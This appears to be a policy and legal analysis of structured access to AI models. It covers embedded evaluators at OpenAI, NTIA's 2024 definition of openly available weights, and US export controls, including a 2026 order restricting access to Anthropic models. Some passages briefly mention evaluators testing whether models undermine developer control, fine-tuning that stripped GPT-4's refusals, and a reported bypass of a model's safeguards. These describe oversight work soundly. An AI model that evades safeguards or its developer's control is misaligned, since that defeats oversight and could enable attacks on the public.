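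Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI are somewhat different. Six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months, looking at whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

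METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which specialises in model internals, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. He welcomes the pilot, since nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but says it falls short of what Altman promised.

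None of the four had published findings when these terms became public, so there is no record yet of how OpenAI uses its right to request redactions.

### Who should choose the examiners?

Developers have good reasons to vet people before giving them access. An evaluator with a helpful-only model could use it to plan a cyberattack, and leaked notes on how to get past a filter would help criminals. Evaluators who work for several companies could pass one company's methods to another. Few critics of the current arrangements want access without any checks.

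They object that the company does the checking. It can turn away people who are likely to embarrass it, and nobody outside may know. Even evaluators who get in have a reason to be careful, because they depend on the company for their next invitation. There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has rejected an evaluator for being critical, but such decisions would be hard to detect. Transluce's right to report which requests OpenAI refused gives some protection after admission, but doesn't help an organisation that OpenAI never invited.

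In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, say companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them disagree in public. They also say evaluators should have the same access as senior staff who do comparable work. Companies should be able to redact only for reasons such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and only for a limited time. Transluce's ban on publishing results about unreleased models exceeds these limits unless it eventually expires.

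OpenAI's published principles for outside assessors include time for the company to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but it's harder to justify for a finding that a company's safety claim is wrong, since the public may be relying on that claim in the meantime.

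Shevlane anticipated the complaint that structured access concentrates power in developers, and replied that open release doesn't share out that power either, because it lets each person use a model freely but gives nobody a say in how others use it. Shevlane thought that governments or civil society bodies should set the rules, and that governments could require developers to give outside researchers a minimum level of access.

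Several proposals would take admission decisions away from the company. Bucknall and Trager suggest a board that weighs the costs and benefits of each research project, with more sensitive access for people who have earned more trust. Their board would be independent of the company's research, which is weaker than independence from the company. They also consider a separate organisation between developers and researchers, but warn that it could break competition law or add to the power of the leading firms. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) likewise recommends an independently mediated programme. Such a body would still need the developers' cooperation, or a law that compels it.

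Safe harbours protect researchers who test models without an invitation. Companies' terms commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so someone who tests safeguards in good faith may lose an account or face a lawsuit. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and others proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for such work, provided the researchers follow rules on disclosure. Signatories of the EU Code make a similar promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test their models and publish the results, unless the evaluators, for example, deliberately disrupt the service or endanger public safety. A safe harbour makes black-box research less risky, but it doesn't give researchers access to output probabilities or activations.

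Embedded evaluation doesn't fill that gap for most researchers, because it admits only a few organisations to work on agreed questions. The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories therefore also ask for wider access for independent researchers. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post, gives another reason, which is that as models become able to do research, outsiders without the best ones will have less capable help with their safety work than company staff do.

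Rejected applicants and dissatisfied evaluators also need somewhere to appeal. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee that will receive its full report. That committee is separate from OpenAI's management but part of the OpenAI Foundation, and the published terms name no outside body that could overrule it. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends clear routes for escalating disputes, along with continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every quarter.

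## What counts as "widely available" in the NTIA report?

NTIA counts a model's weights as widely available when they are open to the general public. Hosted fine-tuning doesn't meet this definition, however much customers can change the model, because they never receive the weights. Sending weights to a few vetted researchers doesn't meet it either. Weights behind a light gate like Llama's still count as widely available, but NTIA left it unclear whether they would if the developer turned many applicants away.

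### A phrase without a definition

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.6 required the Commerce Department, acting through NTIA, to consult the public on "dual-use foundation models" with "widely available" weights and to report back. Dual-use foundation models are, roughly, large general-purpose models that could help someone cause serious harm. The order gave public posting on the internet as an example of wide availability but didn't define the term.

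Wide availability determined only which models NTIA had to study. No company's duties depended on it, since the order's reporting duties, in section 4.2, applied to developers of dual-use foundation models whether or not they released the weights.

NTIA published its request for comment in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February. It acknowledged that "wide availability" had no clear or agreed definition. It asked whether the level of distribution should define the term, and suggested possible thresholds of 10,000 entities, a million entities or open publication. It also asked whether an open model's risks and benefits depend on how people use it, such as through a web page, through an API or on their own machines. That question didn't directly cover fine-tuning APIs for closed models.

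### What commenters proposed

NTIA received 332 comments, many of which objected to any sharp line between open and closed models. The Abundance Institute (2024), a US technology policy group, thought NTIA was trying to divide a spectrum into categories so that officials could judge the risks of each separately. The Open Technology Institute (2024), part of the think tank New America, wanted NTIA to focus on the risk that open models add. Both comments were reasonable, but NTIA still had to decide which models its report covered.

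Castro (2024), of the think tank Center for Data Innovation, proposed the most practical test in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*. Castro rejected counting downloads and borrowed a rule that US tax authorities apply to documents charities must disclose. Under that rule, a document is widely available if the organisation tells people how to download it, provides an exact copy, and lets anyone open it without a fee or special equipment. For AI models, Castro would ask whether people can find the weights on the internet and get them freely. A gated model would count if the platform approves every request automatically. This suggests that a model doesn't count if the developer reviews requests and accepts only some, though Castro didn't say so outright.

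Castro also distinguished availability from openness. He considered a model fully open only if anyone may use it for any purpose at no cost. Llama 2's licence forbids some uses, so the model could be widely available but only partly open.

Meta (2024) suggested limiting "widely available" to frontier models with open access, using categories from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups. This definition mixes what a model can do with who can get it. If a developer posted two models on the same page and on the same terms, only the more advanced one would count as widely available. The definition would also have excluded many of Meta's own releases. In the same comment, Meta called the Llama 2 weights publicly available, although users had to accept its licence first. It said that only a small group of researchers could use Audiobox, a model that generates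 speech and could help people impersonate others.

Hugging Face (2024) wanted NTIA to consider the range of people with access as well as their number. It argued that gated access can widen that range if an independent organisation admits people with well-founded research projects. By that measure, fifty researchers from varied institutions might mean broader access than thousands of customers in one industry. Hugging Face also pointed out that an API with plenty of computing power can make a model available to many more people, whether or not they can get the weights.

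The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body with about 375 member companies, declined to choose a number. Its *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment* (2024) recommended weighing each model's risks, benefits and governance together with the degree and kind of openness. This approach would suit unusual cases, but a developer couldn't tell in advance whether a planned release would count as widely available. In a comment that NTIA quotes, GitHub thought wide availability depended on how platforms spread material, because most of what is posted publicly on the internet stays obscure.

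Commenters also disagreed about whether releasing weights is enough. In *Comments of Public Knowledge*, a submission from a US consumer advocacy group, Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips (2024) compared releasing weights alone to giving away finished software without its source code. They wanted developers to share code, documentation and information about the training data as well. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), an academic paper that several commenters cited, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues required only that the weights be widely available, and allowed some restrictions on who could have them. They considered this consistent with Biden's order, and NTIA adopted a similar definition.

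### The July 2024 definition

NTIA's report covers dual-use foundation models whose weights have been "released openly to the public", either as internet downloads or through "other mechanisms". It also calls these "open foundation models".

The definition applies only to dual-use foundation models, a term NTIA took from the order. Such a model has at least tens of billions of weights, is trained on broad data and works in many settings. It must also perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. Such tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons and finding software flaws for powerful cyberattacks.

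In practice NTIA uses 10 billion weights as the cut-off, so its term leaves out many models that anyone can download. Llama 3 8B is too small and Llama 2 70B is large enough, although NTIA notes that the smaller model outperforms the larger one on several benchmarks. The 8-billion-weight version of DeepSeek's R1 would also be excluded.

NTIA counts weights from any stage of training, including intermediate checkpoints and fine-tuned models, so a developer that keeps its original model private but posts a fine-tuned version has still released weights.

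"Openly to the public" suggests an offer to people in general rather than to a chosen group. NTIA dropped the idea of a numerical threshold, at least from the text. A model posted on an obscure web page meets the definition before anyone downloads it, while one sent to 10,000 vetted researchers arguably doesn't, even though a leak from a group that large is very likely.

The definition contains no licence condition either. NTIA says elsewhere that some licences restrict use and redistribution and can be hard to enforce, but it doesn't say that these restrictions make a model less widely available. It also doesn't say whether gating a model's download does.

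NTIA's examples help fill that gap. The report lists Meta among the developers that have released widely available weights, and calls Llama 2 one of Meta's "open foundation models". Meta had put Llama 2 behind a light gate, so NTIA can't have thought that every gate prevents wide availability. But the report also describes a case where vetted researchers get the weights and the general public doesn't. The dividing line must lie between a form that nearly everyone can pass and a check that admits only selected researchers.

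"Other mechanisms" probably refers to different ways of distributing the same files. NTIA mentions that Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B as a torrent. Handing out copies on hard drives would presumably count too. An API would not count because, as NTIA explains, its users can't directly access the weights.

Whether leaked weights count is less clear, because the definition doesn't say who must release them. "Released" suggests a deliberate decision, and NTIA mostly discusses developers who chose to publish. But in its request for comment, NTIA asked about weights that had become widely available "either inadvertently or purposely", which would include leaks. If leaks don't count, the largest version of the first LLaMA wasn't widely available even when anyone could download it from a torrent. The wording doesn't settle the question, but including leaks makes more sense given NTIA's concern that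 developers can't take weights back.

### Where fine-tuning matters

Ease of fine-tuning affects whether a model is dual-use, not whether its weights are widely available. A model is dual-use if someone could easily modify it to perform well at dangerous tasks, even if the developer has added safeguards to stop people from using those abilities.

In the 2023 GPT-4 experiment, fine-tuning removed most of the model's refusals but little of its ability, which shows why the order disregarded safeguards. Officials who tested only the original version would have learned little about what the model could do after others fine-tuned it.

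SIIA read the dual-use test more narrowly, arguing that a large model shouldn't count if its safeguards make it extremely difficult to modify for dangerous purposes. This reading fits the words "easily modified" and would reward developers for building safeguards that last. It fits less well when a model already has the dangerous ability and the safeguards merely hide it, because such safeguards don't exempt a model under the order. Few models would qualify for SIIA's exemption at present, since published defences tend to weaken as fine-tuning continues.

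Garcia and colleagues had the opposite concern, that the category would be too broad and the label could lead regulators to burden ordinary tools because of possible misuse. A general-purpose model's skill with language and code can be used for harm as well as good, so most capable general-purpose models are dual-use.

The dual-use test doesn't specify who would modify the model. A developer can always retrain its own model, so a model can be dual-use even if no customer can fine-tune it. When a host lets customers fine-tune a model on their own data, more people can change it, but the weights stay on the host's machines.

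### Each form of access under the definition

The table assumes that the model is large and capable enough to be dual-use.

| Form of access | Are the weights widely available? | Basis in NTIA's text |
|---|---|---|
| Inference API | No | Users can't access the weights |
| Hosted fine-tuning | No | Customers change the model, but the host keeps the weights |
| Hosted fine-tuning with a downloadable adapter | The open-weight base model's are; the adapter is doubtful if the customer posts it | NTIA includes fine-tuned weights but doesn't mention adapters |
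| Download after accepting a licence or getting automatic approval | Almost certainly | NTIA calls Llama 2 an open foundation model |
| Download after individual review | Doubtful | Depends on how selective the review is; NTIA gives no test |
| Weights sent to vetted researchers | No | NTIA contrasts this with access for the general public |
| Research access on the developer's machines | No | The developer keeps the weights |
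| Open download or public torrent | Yes | A release to the public |
| Public leak | Doubtful, but probably yes | The definition doesn't say who must release the weights |

The adapter makes little practical difference. A Tinker customer who downloads one has a private file, which isn't a public release. Even if the customer posts the file, NTIA's definition might not cover it, because an adapter is far too small to be a foundation model by itself. The base model is also already public, and anyone with suitable data could have trained a similar adapter.

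Access is harder to classify when a developer reviews each request individually. One developer might ask applicants about their employer and purpose, then approve 95% of them. Another might accept only biologists whose universities have signed a contract. Only the first comes close to releasing the weights to the public, but NTIA doesn't say what approval rate would make a selected group count as the public. Castro's test is easier to apply because it depends on whether approval is automatic, but a developer could avoid it by having an employee glance at each form and approve everyone.

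NTIA was aware that customers could weaken a closed model's safeguards through a fine-tuning API, and cited the GPT-4 experiment. It thought the danger was easier to manage with an API, because the host can screen the training data and add safety examples. Those measures don't work reliably once someone has the weights.

In an appendix, NTIA sketches how an agency might respond if AI made it easier to build a weapon. A grid combines four levels of expertise, from an average person to a specialist with a doctorate, with four levels of difficulty in getting the materials. For eight of the 16 combinations, the possible responses include security controls on using an API to fine-tune closed models on certain data, such as biological or chemical data. The grid is only an illustration, but it shows that officials can regulate hosted fine-tuning without treating it as a release of weights.

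### Marginal risk

NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what people could already do. It compared them with closed models, with other technology such as search engines, and with models whose weights were already public. In simplified form,

marginal risk = expected harm if the weights are released − expected harm if they are not

Suppose criminals could cause $10 million of damage a year with existing tools, and releasing a new model's weights would raise this to $12 million. The marginal risk of the release is $2 million a year. If the developer had already offered the model through a fine-tuning API, criminals might already be causing $11 million of damage a year, and releasing the weights would add only $1 million. A risky fine-tuning service can therefore make a later release of the weights look less dangerous.

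This kind of comparison guards against blaming AI for information that people can easily find elsewhere. Castro gives the example of a model that explains how to make a bomb. He argues that if a search engine finds the same instructions, treating the two differently would be inconsistent and ineffective.

Hugging Face listed conditions under which open weights could be riskier than an API. The misuse must require fine-tuning that the API doesn't allow, the malicious content must be easy for an automatic system to recognise, and the host's safeguards must withstand basic attempts to evade them. Where these conditions aren't met, such as when a host's filter misses coded requests, keeping the weights private protects the public less.

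Marginal reasoning can also understate harm that builds up over many releases. If ten models each add $1 million of damage, the total rises by $10 million, even though no single release looks much worse than the one before. NTIA partly anticipated this problem, writing that it isn't wise to distribute an unsafe open model just because equally unsafe systems exist, and that officials should manage the risks of both open and closed models.

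### NTIA's conclusion

NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that the government should restrict open weights or that it never should. Most research examined models that developers had already released, so it revealed little about future ones. Evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might emerge only after its weights were released, when the release could no longer be reversed.

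NTIA therefore recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with set thresholds, and act if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits. Possible actions included requiring developers to get a licence before release, letting the public use a model only on a host's machines, and banning all public distribution, including through an API. NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks.

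Leading closed models could give policymakers some warning about open models, which tend to match them later. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway". Among commenters, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated the delay at about a year and a half, while Unlearn.AI, a company that develops AI for medical research, said six months to a year. Meta thought that nobody could give a general estimate.

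NTIA's public message favoured openness more than this cautious advice might suggest. *Position Paper* (2024), which argues that AI governance should pay more attention to model access, notes that NTIA also issued a statement explicitly supporting open source in July 2024.

### Legal force and later policy

The report advised the president and imposed no rules, so its definition neither gave developers new duties nor exempted them from existing ones.

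President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later, he ordered officials to review what agencies had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his policy. The NTIA report contained no rule to repeal, but the order behind its proposed monitoring programme was no longer in force.

No later federal rule seems to have adopted NTIA's definition, and none has formally replaced it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open-source and open-weight models, which it describes as models that developers make freely available for anyone in the world to download and modify. Read literally, this would exclude a gated model whose developer rejects applicants from certain countries. But the plan uses the phrase as a description, not a legal test. US export rules have their own term, "published".

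Researchers still cite NTIA's report for its conclusion. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, from October 2026, says the report found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights but that the government should prepare to act. That finding reflects the evidence in mid-2024, when NTIA believed that no model, open or closed, gave more help with biological or chemical weapons than information already on the internet.

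## How do US export controls treat weights and remote access?

US export rules can cover a model's weights unless the developer has published them. It is much less clear whether the rules cover a person abroad who only sends questions to a model on American servers. For years the Commerce Department treated remote use as a service outside the rules. In June 2026 it required a licence for any foreigner to use two Anthropic models, but withdrew the requirement 18 days later, which left the legal question open.

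### Exports, releases and deemed exports

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) restrict exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In these rules, "technology" means information, such as a drawing of an engine part, that is needed to develop, produce or use an item.

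The rules apply to a model if someone has exported it or released it to a foreign person, unless it is exempt because it is already published. Even when the rules apply, an export doesn't always need a licence. That depends on whether BIS has put the item on its control list, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. Most ordinary software can go to most countries without a licence.

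Sending weights from California to a laboratory in Toronto is an export, even over the internet. The rules also treat releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident, or a company incorporated outside the United States. A developer in San Francisco that gives controlled weights to an Indian engineer on a temporary work visa has probably made a deemed export to India.

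A release has to reveal the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts that, in its *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), BIS said that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release and that merely potential access isn't one at all. For example, a visitor who walks past a server holding the weights hasn't received them.

### What "published" means

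Section 734.7 of the EAR exempts technology and software "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination", so publishing them removes obligations under the regulations. The examples in the government's online text, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, include public websites, libraries, open conferences and subscriptions that anyone can buy.

The rule has exceptions for some encryption software and for files that a machine can use directly to make a gun, which stay controlled even when anyone can download them. BIS could try to add dangerous models to the exceptions, but the August 2026 text contains no such exception.

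The exemption depends on whether the public can get the item and whether recipients may pass it on. The number of people who have it doesn't matter, as in NTIA's definition. The rule doesn't mention AI licences, so the answers in the table follow from its general wording.

| How the developer provides the model | Can the public get the weights? | May recipients pass them on? | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
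| Posts weights under a permissive licence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Posts weights with limits on use, as Meta did with Llama | Yes, if nearly anyone can pass the gate | Yes, with the licence attached | Probably |
| Gives weights to researchers who may not share them | No | No | No |
| Serves the model through an API | No | Users have no weights to pass on | No |

Limits on use don't obviously rule out the exemption, because the test in section 734.7 concerns only limits on dissemination. Meta requires anyone who redistributes Llama to include its licence, which could be read strictly as a limit on dissemination. On that reading, though, hardly any open-source software would qualify, because even permissive licences require notices.

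Meta's gate raises a separate doubt about whether the weights are publicly available, but the licence allows ungated copies, and the public can get the weights from those. The Llama 4 models that handle images are a harder case, because Meta excludes people living in the European Union, which looks more like a limit on who may have the weights than on what they may do with them.

Research-only weights meet neither condition if recipients can't share them, as with AlphaFold 3. One of the rule's examples covers material sent to researchers doing fundamental research, but only if the sender intends it to become public once it is accepted for publication. That fits a draft paper better than weights a developer means to keep restricted. The rule doesn't address leaks. After LLaMA's weights appeared on a torrent, anyone could get them, but Meta had not given permission to pass them on.

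If a developer let anyone download its weights but forbade them to share copies, the weights would be "widely available" in NTIA's sense but arguably not "published" under the export rules.

### Closed weights under the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first put model weights on its control list in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, dealt mostly with chips but also created entry 4E091 for weights. The entry covered closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, and BIS defined "closed" as not published under section 734.7.

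Developers needed a licence to send such weights anywhere abroad. BIS would normally refuse one, except for the United States' closest partners. Companies based in 18 partner countries and territories, including Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, could receive weights without a licence if they met security conditions. The rule also let developers in the United States or those places give their own foreign employees access without a licence.

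BIS exempted published weights because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. It knew of no open-weight model that had been trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best published one, since an adversary would have no reason to steal the weaker model. The control would therefore cover fewer closed models each time someone released a better open model.

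Fine-tuning counted towards the total training compute. If a developer used 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a closed model and another 3 × 10²⁴ to fine-tune it, the total would be 1.01 × 10²⁶, and the export controls would cover the tuned version but not the original.

People who fine-tuned published weights got an allowance. Their version stayed exempt, even if they kept it private, as long as the extra training used no more than the larger of two amounts:

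allowance = max(2 × 10²⁵, 0.25 × N)

Here N is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one. The second amount applies once N exceeds 8 × 10²⁵. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per weight for each token, so someone tuning all 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 405B would reach the smaller allowance, 2 × 10²⁵ operations, only after about 8 trillion tokens, far more than any ordinary customer uses.

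BIS placed "no new restrictions" on using the most advanced models through applications and APIs. It wanted the models' weights to stay in secure places while people around the world kept using them remotely. Seventeen months later, the Commerce Department, which oversees BIS, restricted that kind of remote use.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. As of May 2026, the rule was unenforced but still legally in effect, though many accounts treat it as gone. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains that Commerce had only begun the process of rescinding it. Commerce also withdrew a later draft rule that would have required approval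 for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, as Bloomberg Government reported in *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

### The June 2026 order

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. From April 2026, the company let only a few dozen organisations use Mythos, mostly to repair their own systems. In June it publicly released Fable 5, which the law firm HSF Kramer describes as essentially Mythos with added safeguards.

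A researcher at Amazon then reported a way around those safeguards. Officials and Anthropic disagree about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the method could unlock a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had turned up a few minor flaws the government already knew about, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

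On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. BIS doesn't have to consult the public first or publish such letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used them fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letter to Anthropic required a licence before any foreign person, in any country, could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

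Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it turned both models off for everyone, including American customers the order didn't apply to. The European Union also lost access, only days after Anthropic had offered it Mythos, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. A second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

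Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had negotiated with the government and never challenged the order in court. In the meantime, it had also changed its privacy policy to say it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If it can check those reliably, a similar future order might cut off only foreign users.

### Was access to the models an export?

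The order rested on the claims that the EAR cover the models, that using a model remotely is an export or release, that no exemption applies, and that Commerce may require a licence for every foreign person.

The weights are the easiest part of Anthropic's models to fit under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls them the actual technology item but notes that they never leave Anthropic's servers. A control on weights would apply to Anthropic's foreign employees but not to its customers.

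Commerce instead named the models themselves. Mayer Brown says in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that Commerce had never before treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Under the EAR, technology must be information needed to develop, produce or use another item the regulations cover, and Commerce didn't identify that item.

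Each reading creates a problem for Commerce. If the controlled item is the weights, it is probably technology, but customers never receive it. If the item is the running model or its capabilities, customers do receive something, but it is doubtful that the EAR cover it.

BIS had long treated the use of software on someone else's servers as a service. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies rely on and which were still on the BIS website in June 2026. Under this approach, a customer in Toronto who uses an American program through a browser hasn't imported the program.

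The same reasoning applies to a served model, whose customers never see the weights or the code. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) writes that access to a capability crosses the border, not possession of the technology. He expects that distinction to erode as more powerful systems run in the cloud.

An agency may change its reading of its own rules, but US courts generally expect it to acknowledge the change and give reasons. A confidential letter to one company is a poor way to do that. The AI Diffusion Rule makes the change harder to explain, because in 2025 BIS considered the risks of advanced models and still chose not to restrict APIs.

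Loveless, an export lawyer, sets out the government's side in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. On this view, export controls have always covered intangible technology, and a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they are meant to govern. If officials thought foreigners could unlock dangerous abilities, it was prudent to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. This is a good argument for acting quickly, but it doesn't show that access is an export.

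Commerce could argue that users can extract a model's abilities through its answers. In distillation, someone sends a model many questions and trains another model on the replies. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this to Claude. If enough access gives a competitor much of what the weights would, Commerce could say that the difference between access and release is only technical.

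Harvard Law Review argues, by comparison with ordinary software, that a model's answers shouldn't count as a release just because someone could use them for distillation. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. A skilled person can, with difficulty, work backwards from object code to something like the source, but the EAR still exclude object code from deemed exports.

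The comparison is limited because the exclusion applies only to releases inside the United States, and sending object code abroad is still an export. The exclusion therefore helps foreign customers in the United States more than those abroad. For customers abroad, the better reply is that distillation produces a different model with its own weights, and nobody sends them Anthropic's weights. Distillation also takes a very large number of queries, which a host can try to detect and limit. Distillation could justify controls on bulk use more easily than a licence requirement for a single query.

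**Controlled outputs.** A more promising argument is that export controls apply to a model's answers, which do reach the user. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the rules depend on the content of information, regardless of who or what produced it. By that reasoning, if an engineer needs a licence to email certain radar designs to a foreign company, a host should need one before its model supplies the same designs.

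The article's evidence comes from the Law Reform Institute, which worked with an export specialist to test public models from four leading US developers. Each model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of military equipment. The testers asked plain questions and didn't try to defeat safeguards, but they didn't build anything to check whether the information was correct. The tests concerned the State Department's separate rules for military equipment, so they support the general argument more than they support Commerce's order under the EAR.

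On this view, the exporter is usually the company that runs the model, because it decides who gets access and what safeguards apply. Civil liability is strict, so the company could break the rules even if a user had tricked its model. It would have to judge in seconds whether an answer contains controlled technology and where the user comes from, though an expert can take hours to decide the first question alone.

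Rozenshtein thinks the EAR's definition of technology arguably covers some outputs. But the June order applied to every answer, including a recipe or a translated letter. To defend it this way, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, the factual point the two sides disputed. Harvard Law Review adds that answers nobody has asked for yet are at most potential access, which BIS has said isn't a release. The outputs argument therefore supports controlling particular answers much better than controlling a whole model.

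**Could a served model be "published"?** Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could plausibly rely on section 734.7, which it describes as an exemption for widely disseminated software. The section's wording makes this difficult because, although anyone could pay to use Fable 5, nobody outside Anthropic could obtain or redistribute the model. The section's example of a subscription open to everyone doesn't help, because it concerns people who obtain the published information itself. Mythos 5 is even further from qualifying, since Anthropic chose who could use it.

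Just Security argues that a reply to one user usually isn't published, because the host created it for that person and not for the public. An answer that repeats material from a public website can be exempt from the controls, but a new combination of public facts may not be.

The exemption is more useful as an answer to Commerce's own theory that using Fable 5 reveals the model's technology. If that is right, Anthropic had been revealing the technology to anyone who signed up, and Commerce would have to explain why it was still unavailable to the public. Commerce could reply that Anthropic's terms restrict what customers do with the answers, or that each customer sees only a fragment of the technology. But the second reply also weakens the claim that ordinary use releases the model.

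**May Commerce require a licence for everyone?** Lutnick relied on two powers. The first, in section 744.22 of the EAR, covers military-intelligence uses and users in countries such as China and Russia. It might support a ban on access for Russian intelligence, but it is hard to see how it covers a legal assistant in Canada. The second lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It isn't limited to particular countries, but it still applies only if there is an export, reexport or transfer.

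The government could also try to restrict remote access through emergency sanctions powers, which the Treasury already uses to limit some cloud services for Russia. But Congress has barred the use of those powers against "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. BIS could also create a public entry on its control list for models with certain abilities. Mayer Brown thinks developers would then at least know what worries the government. But listing a model wouldn't settle whether using it remotely counts as exporting it.

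Under current rules, the case against the order looks stronger. BIS's past statements weigh against treating access as a release, and the best argument for the order would justify a narrower control than the one Commerce imposed.

### A bill and a lawsuit

Congress could settle the point about remote use by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to items that the EAR cover. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it was still pending on 30 June 2026 and apparently hasn't become law since. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

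A court could also have settled the question. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion had built its product on Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use it. Legion argued that the order went beyond the export control statutes. It asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

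Commerce withdrew the order a week later, and the court doesn't appear to have ruled on Legion's arguments. Judges normally dismiss a case once the challenged order is withdrawn, though they can continue if the government could easily reissue it. Legion could point out that Commerce withdrew the order without giving up its claim to the power.

### Tuning a model from abroad

None of these sources discusses foreign customers who fine-tune a model on American servers, but their arguments have fairly clear implications for that case. A company in Brazil that fine-tunes GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's API, for example, changes the weights without receiving them.

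If remote use of a model is a service, so is remote tuning. An export involves sending an item and a release involves revealing it, and neither definition depends on who can alter the item. The Brazilian company has far more influence over the model than an ordinary user, but that makes no difference under export law as BIS has traditionally read it. If Commerce's reading in June was right, however, the company would need permission to tune any model that it needed permission to query.

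Fine-tuning adds little to the distillation argument, since the customer still learns about the model mainly from its answers. It does more to strengthen the argument from controlled outputs, because a tuned model may stop refusing to give out controlled information. On Just Security's analysis, the host would probably still be the exporter, even though the customer chose the training data. A rule aimed at controlled outputs could require a licence only for tuning on sensitive subjects, much like the security controls NTIA sketched for biological and chemical data.

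A customer's fine-tuning data can cause a separate export-control problem. If an American manufacturer tunes a model on export-controlled drawings and lets its foreign engineers use it, the model's answers may reveal what was in the drawings. The manufacturer could then be making deemed exports of its own technology, whether or not the model itself is controlled.

Export controls apply differently when the customer can take the weights away. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS warned cloud companies about training a covered model for a customer headquartered, or with a parent headquartered, outside the partner countries. The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. BIS was concerned that the customer would receive the finished weights, which doesn't happen when OpenAI fine-tunes GPT-4.1 for a customer.

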